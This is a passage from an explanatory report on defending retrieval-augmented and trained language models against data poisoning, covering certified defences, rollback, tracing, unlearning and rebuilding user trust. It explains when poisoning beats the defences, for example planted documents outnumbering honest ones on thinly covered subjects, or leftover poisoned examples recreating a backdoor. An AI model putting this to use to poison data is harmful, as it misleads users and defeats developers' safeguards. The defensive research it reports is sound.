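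The researchers measured RobustRAG's guarantee by checking, for each question, whether any planted document could remove the right answer. On one set of 100 questions, with ten documents each and the model Mistral-7B, an ordinary retrieval system answered 69% correctly without an attack. RobustRAG answered 71% correctly, and for 38% of the questions, no single planted document could have stopped it from giving the right answer. Under the PoisonedRAG attack, the ordinary system fell to 16% and RobustRAG scored 72%. The 38% figure is lower because it covers the worst document anyone could write. It also counts any reply that contains the right answer, even one that hedges.

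RobustRAG took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as an ordinary system. It also reads each document separately, so it is poorly suited to questions that require combining facts from several documents.

The guarantee shrinks as the number of planted documents grows, and it disappears when they make up five of the ten retrieved. If most of the documents support the same false answer, the system may give that answer confidently. The planted documents don't have to be a majority, because many of the retrieved documents may not contain the answer. If only two of the ten do, two planted documents can match them. Subjects with little coverage therefore remain easy to attack, which fits the theory of poisoning.

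### Choosing which documents to believe

Later systems try to pick out the trustworthy documents before the model answers. *ReliabilityRAG* (2025) links every pair of documents that contradict each other, then looks for the largest set with no contradictions. It also uses the documents' search ranking as a sign of reliability. Xiang and colleagues chose not to rely on rankings because attackers can manipulate them. The better choice depends on how hard the search engine is to manipulate.

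*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares small groups of documents instead of single ones. The system converts each group into a list of numbers representing its meaning and finds the smallest region containing more than half of the groups. It then builds its evidence from the group at the centre. With 20% of the retrieved documents poisoned, it answered 71% of the questions in one dataset correctly and gave the attacker's answer to 1%.

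The guarantee requires more than half of the groups to be free of poison, which is stricter than requiring most of the documents to be sound. For example, ten documents form 120 groups of three. One planted document leaves 84 clean groups, but two leave only 56, which is less than half. With groups of two, the method tolerates two planted documents but not three. Even when the guarantee holds, it only limits how far poison can move the meaning of the combined evidence, and a small movement could still change a date or a price.

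Two other defences are based on opposite assumptions about what poisoned documents look like. *RAGSentinel* (2026) removes documents that differ from the rest, and its guarantee requires an honest majority. *GuardRAG* (2026) removes clusters of documents that seem coordinated. Like CoordGuard, it can miss a small number of planted documents and discard honest ones that closely agree. An attacker who knows which defence a system uses can choose how many documents to plant accordingly.

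Neither kind of filter checks facts. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025) gives the example of a document that places Mount Everest in Spain. This document looks much like the correct one to a search component, since both are about where Everest is. The paper concludes that defence against such a document has to happen when the model writes its answer.

### Returning to a version that worked

When monitoring shows that a system has got worse, the owner should first stop it from taking in new data. Otherwise an attacker can add bad documents as fast as the owner removes them, and a product that learns from its users will keep learning from the attacker. The owner can then restore an earlier version while looking for the cause.

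If the owner has saved 32 weekly versions and the system has stayed bad since it first declined, five tests can find the last good one. The owner tests the middle version, discards the half that can't contain the change, and repeats. This works only if each test is large enough to detect the decline and the attacker hasn't corrupted the test questions. A slow attack may also have begun before the oldest saved version.

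Restoring an older version removes everything the system has learned since. A shop's assistant with a six-week-old document collection might quote old prices. The owner of a retrieval system can restore the old collection and add the new documents again in batches, checking each batch. A model's developer can do something similar with checkpoints, which are copies saved during training. If the poison entered in the last fifth of a training run, the developer needs to repeat only that fifth, provided they have a checkpoint from before then and a record of the order of the data.

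### Tracing the bad data

To trace a bad answer in a retrieval system, the owner needs a record of which documents the model received. The simplest test is to remove one document at a time and ask the question again, which takes five runs for five documents. The test can fail if two planted documents support the same false answer, since removing either one leaves the other in place. Removing every possible pair takes another ten runs.

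Tran and colleagues describe methods that make this search more systematic. ContextCite and AttnTrace estimate which passages contributed to an answer. RAGOrigin and RAGForensics look for the documents responsible, using evidence such as each document's search ranking, its relevance to the question and how much the answer depends on it. Tran and colleagues call these methods largely diagnostic, because the methods start after somebody has noticed a bad answer. They are harder to apply to vague answers than to plainly false ones, because the owner first has to decide whether the vagueness was justified.

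Tracing is harder in training data, because a model contains no record of which examples led to each answer. If the model's performance has declined generally, there is no distinctive phrase to search for, but the developer can retrain without particular sources and see whether the score recovers. If one of 16 sources is poisoned, the developer can find it in four rounds by halving the list each time, but every round requires training another model. Using smaller models would take less compute, although the poison may not affect them in the same way.

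### Removing poison from a model

The owner of a retrieval system can usually end a planted document's effect by deleting it, along with any copies and stored answers based on it. Deleting a training example doesn't change a model that has already learned from it, so the only sure way to remove the example's effect is to retrain the model without it.

A search company can delete a document in seconds, but retraining a model takes much longer. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter for every token. The largest model in Souly and colleagues' experiment had 13 billion parameters and trained on about 260 billion tokens, so retraining it would take about 2 × 10²² operations. A graphics processor that averages 400 trillion operations per second would need about 14,000 hours. Leading commercial models are much larger, and their developers would also have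 to repeat the fine-tuning and safety tests.

Training separate models on different parts of the data can reduce the amount of retraining needed after poisoning is found. With 100 such models, ten known poisoned examples would affect about ten models on average, and the developer could leave the other 90 or so alone. But with 250 poisoned examples, about 92 of the models would need retraining.

Machine unlearning aims to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain examples, without retraining it. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (2024), Pawelczyk and colleagues tested several practical methods on image classifiers and language models, against attacks that included indiscriminate and targeted poisoning. The methods failed to remove the effects of the poison, even with a fairly large computing budget, though some showed signs of being useful. The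 researchers knew which examples were poisoned, but a real developer often doesn't.

Corrective unlearning aims to remove the effects of poisoned data when developers have found only some of it. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024), Goel and colleagues found that most methods worked only if the developer had identified most of the bad data. Even retraining from scratch without the identified examples had this limitation, because the rest of the poison stayed in the training set. One method had limited success when only a small part of the poison had been identified.

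Retraining is the most dependable fix, but only if the developer first removes enough of the poison, and how much is enough depends on the attack. Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents, so removing 200 of 250 would probably be enough. But if an attacker planted 5,000 and the developer removed 90% of them, the remaining 500 could recreate the backdoor. When the developer doesn't know how many there are, discarding a whole suspect source is safer than picking out individual examples, even though it also discards some good data.

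After a repair, the owner has to test the system on the questions it got wrong and on a private set of questions covering everything else. A good score on the failed questions alone might only mean that someone corrected those answers. The owner also has to block the route the bad data took, or the next update may let it back in.

### Getting people to use it again

People who have stopped using a system may not notice that it works again. In the flood-forecasting experiment by Leffrang and colleagues, participants' use of the advice grew over the rounds after one bad error, which suggests that good performance can restore reliance. But those participants kept seeing the advice, while someone who has switched to another chatbot doesn't see the repaired system's correct answers.

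Even people who keep using the system may need several right answers to make up for each wrong one. Under the simple trust formula from the quiz-team experiment, the assistant whose expected trust fell from 75% to 64% after two errors would need six right answers in a row to get back to 75%. The formula predicted real players' behaviour poorly, so these numbers are only an illustration.

Explanations can also help. In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026), people each solved 30 problems with a simulated AI adviser that was right 71% or 64% of the time. Some answered science questions, and others were doctors diagnosing invented patients. For each problem, they gave an answer, saw the AI's advice, gave a final answer and learned the correct answer. They then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

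When doctors' trust in the AI was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses that differed from their own first answer, compared with 40% at other times. The researchers then showed some participants a short explanation supporting the AI's advice whenever their trust was below 5.

Showing explanations when people's trust in the AI was low reduced inappropriate reliance by 9% to 38%, depending on the task, and made their final answers more accurate. Inappropriate reliance here is the rate at which people rejected correct advice plus the rate at which they accepted wrong advice. Showing explanations all the time worked less well and made the doctors less accurate overall. A message saying that the AI was thinking, followed by a ten-second wait, didn't clearly help.

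The researchers repeated the test with a real language model, Llama 3.1 8B, and 30 people in each group. With no explanations, people whose trust was low rejected 65% of the correct advice that differed from their first answer. They rejected 44% when the system showed explanations at low trust and counterarguments at high trust.

The study didn't test recovery from an attack. The simulated AI's accuracy stayed the same throughout, so participants never saw it fail badly and then improve. They also weren't told of any data poisoning and couldn't switch to another product. The method relied on participants reporting their trust after every problem. When Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from behaviour alone, they couldn't reliably detect low trust.

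Adding explanations to a system whose repair hasn't worked could also lead people to rely on it before they should. In the experiment by Fan and colleagues, convincing explanations led people to trust wrong answers almost as much as right ones.

Operators can also tell users what happened, but the evidence that this works is indirect. In Sun and Cryder's scenario study, people kept trusting an algorithm that had corrected its own error, which suggests that news of a repair may help. No experiment described here tested whether users come back after being told that an AI's data had been poisoned.

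Even if disclosure doesn't restore trust, telling users which subjects and dates were affected lets them recheck the answers they acted on and keep using the parts of the system that were sound. The owner could also publish the old and new scores on the affected subjects and let an outside group run the test. People who stopped using the system could then judge the repair before relying on it again.
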